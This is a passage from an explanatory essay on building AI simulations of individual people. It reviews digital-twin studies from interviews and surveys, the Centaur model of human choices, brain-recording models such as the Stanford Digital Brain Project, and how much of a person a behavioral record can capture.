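The interview gives the model information about the individual. The transcripts state the answers to about one in ten questions and contain evidence for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The Qwen result shows that a model needing fairly little computation can do well at predicting a person's answers, although its training included answers to the same kind of survey.

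The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in economic games, in which participants divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of simulations given interviews were off by 0.28 on average. Guessing the average choice for every participant was equally accurate, while participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The interviews apparently did little to help predict what people would do with money.

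### New questions for digital twins

Survey researchers call such imitations digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public data set for building them, from 2,058 Americans who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins predicted people's answers to questions held back from the same surveys 88 percent as accurately as the people's own repeat answers did.

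In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. Their accuracy score measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

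| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers hardly improved accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Even a perfect copy would not reach a correlation of 1, because people are inconsistent, but that inconsistency is probably too small to explain a result this low.

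Park and colleagues originally reported higher correlations, of 0.66 and above, mostly because they calculated them differently. They compared a person with a simulation across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared many people with their twins on one question. Suppose every twin gives the national average answer to every question. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dentists, so each twin's answers will still correlate with its person's across questions. But all the twins give the same answer about dentists, so their answers can't show which people dislike dentists least. Comparing across people is therefore the better way to judge whether a model has captured an individual.

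In their revised version, Park and colleagues tested for the same failure. Simulations given only demographics agreed more with a generic simulation, which was given no information about the person, than with the person. When the interview and surveys were added, agreement was 73 percent with the person and 64 percent with the generic simulation. The result may differ from Peng's partly because the language model was newer. It could also differ because the General Social Survey is old and widely discussed, while Peng's studies were new. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

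### Centaur

Other researchers want to model how people in general make choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each experiment as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B further on this text, leaving its original parameters unchanged and adding 0.15 percent more. The training took about five days on one chip.

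The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from training and measured the probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. The geometric mean was about 64 percent for Centaur, 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and 56 percent for the original Llama. Centaur also did better than the specialized models when the researchers changed an experiment's story or added a third option to a two-option game.

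Centaur's training data left out logical reasoning. On that task, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did, but it assigned the actual responses a probability of only about 19 percent. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers per question. If every response was a choice among five, assigning each answer a probability of 20 percent would have done slightly better.

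Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether the model understands the experiments. They replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A." A person would choose A, but Centaur tended to keep giving answers that suited the original task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares Centaur to a student who has overprepared for an exam and learned tricks for guessing the answers. Science (2025) reports other ways Centaur behaves unlike a person, including recalling too many digits and responding impossibly fast.

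*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that Centaur models behavior without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. That matters to psychologists and would rule Centaur out as an emulation, but it isn't an objection if only behavior counts. Liu and Ding's result is an objection even then, because people and the model would behave differently in the case they describe.

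### Models trained on brain recordings

A modeler can also train a network on brain activity, as researchers did for the mouse visual cortex. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts how the human brain responds to complex stimuli, according to the company's *Introducing TRIBE v2*.

Stanford University announced a larger effort on November 2. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, seventy times as long as Park's interviews. In the first experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced.

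The project will use two kinds of scanner because neither is good at both locating and timing brain activity. Powerful MRI machines locate activity to about a millimeter but track it slowly, through changes in blood flow. A wearable helmet detects the brain's magnetic fields from one millisecond to the next but is worse at locating their source.

The Stanford Digital Brain Project aims to predict how a brain will respond to sights and sounds, mental tasks, diseases and treatments (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, describes the medical use as finding where to disturb a diseased brain so that it moves to a healthy state (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026). When Chan's article appeared, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

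This goal is more demanding than matching behavior, because a model that gives the right answer through the wrong internal activity would fail. It is still far from an emulation, because MRI gives one number for a cubic millimeter of human cortex, which holds around 30,000 neurons and several hundred million synapses. The institute hopes that fitting both kinds of recording and the participants' behavior together will yield a model with finer resolution than either scanner. This is still a hypothesis, and the plan includes testing the model on new conditions and other groups' data and comparing it with simpler models.

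Neuroscientists also disagree about what they would learn from such a model. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a published exchange between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether predicting brain activity helps explain it, and whether the explanation has to include the body.

### How much of a person fits in the record

People who expect matching a person's behavior to take little compute think most of the brain's biology makes no difference to behavior, so a trained model can leave it out. Christiano points out that a faithful account of a computer chip could include the physical processes that occasionally flip a bit by mistake, but a model can reproduce what the chip does without them. He also finds it hard to name a task where the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are useful because of a feature that simpler units lack. Better design made copies of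 a rat neuron a thousand times smaller, which supports his view.

The opposing argument is that a short record of behavior fits too many possible people. At one bit per character, one of Park's interviews contains roughly 32,000 bits, less than a five-hundredth of the lifelong diary imagined earlier. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of inputs fully captures a person. A model built from an interview, like one built from the diary, is most likely to go wrong in situations the record doesn't cover.

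Both arguments can be right. Suppose a million yes-or-no settings, far fewer than the brain has synapses, captured everything relevant about someone's behavior. The program would then be small. But if the record left just 20 of those settings undetermined, about a million different versions of the person would fit it equally well. These versions might differ on decisions the record doesn't cover, such as whether to forgive a brother, and more computing power wouldn't show which version was correct.

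Longer records should improve the match, though perhaps slowly. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, the share of matched answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Five times as much of the same kind of interview therefore raised the share by about two percentage points. Asking different questions or observing people's behavior might help more.

The tests so far also say little about people who know the original well. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes scoring a copy by how well a judge can tell it from the original:

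$$\text{score} = 1 - |2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$$

The copy scores 1 with a stranger who is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, but 0.5 with a wife who is right three-quarters of the time. The score also depends on how the judge spaces the questions. Ten conversations over six months can show that the copy hasn't changed, while ten thousand in a week may mostly show that it contradicts itself. Brunet notes that nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires or short tests of general human-likeness.
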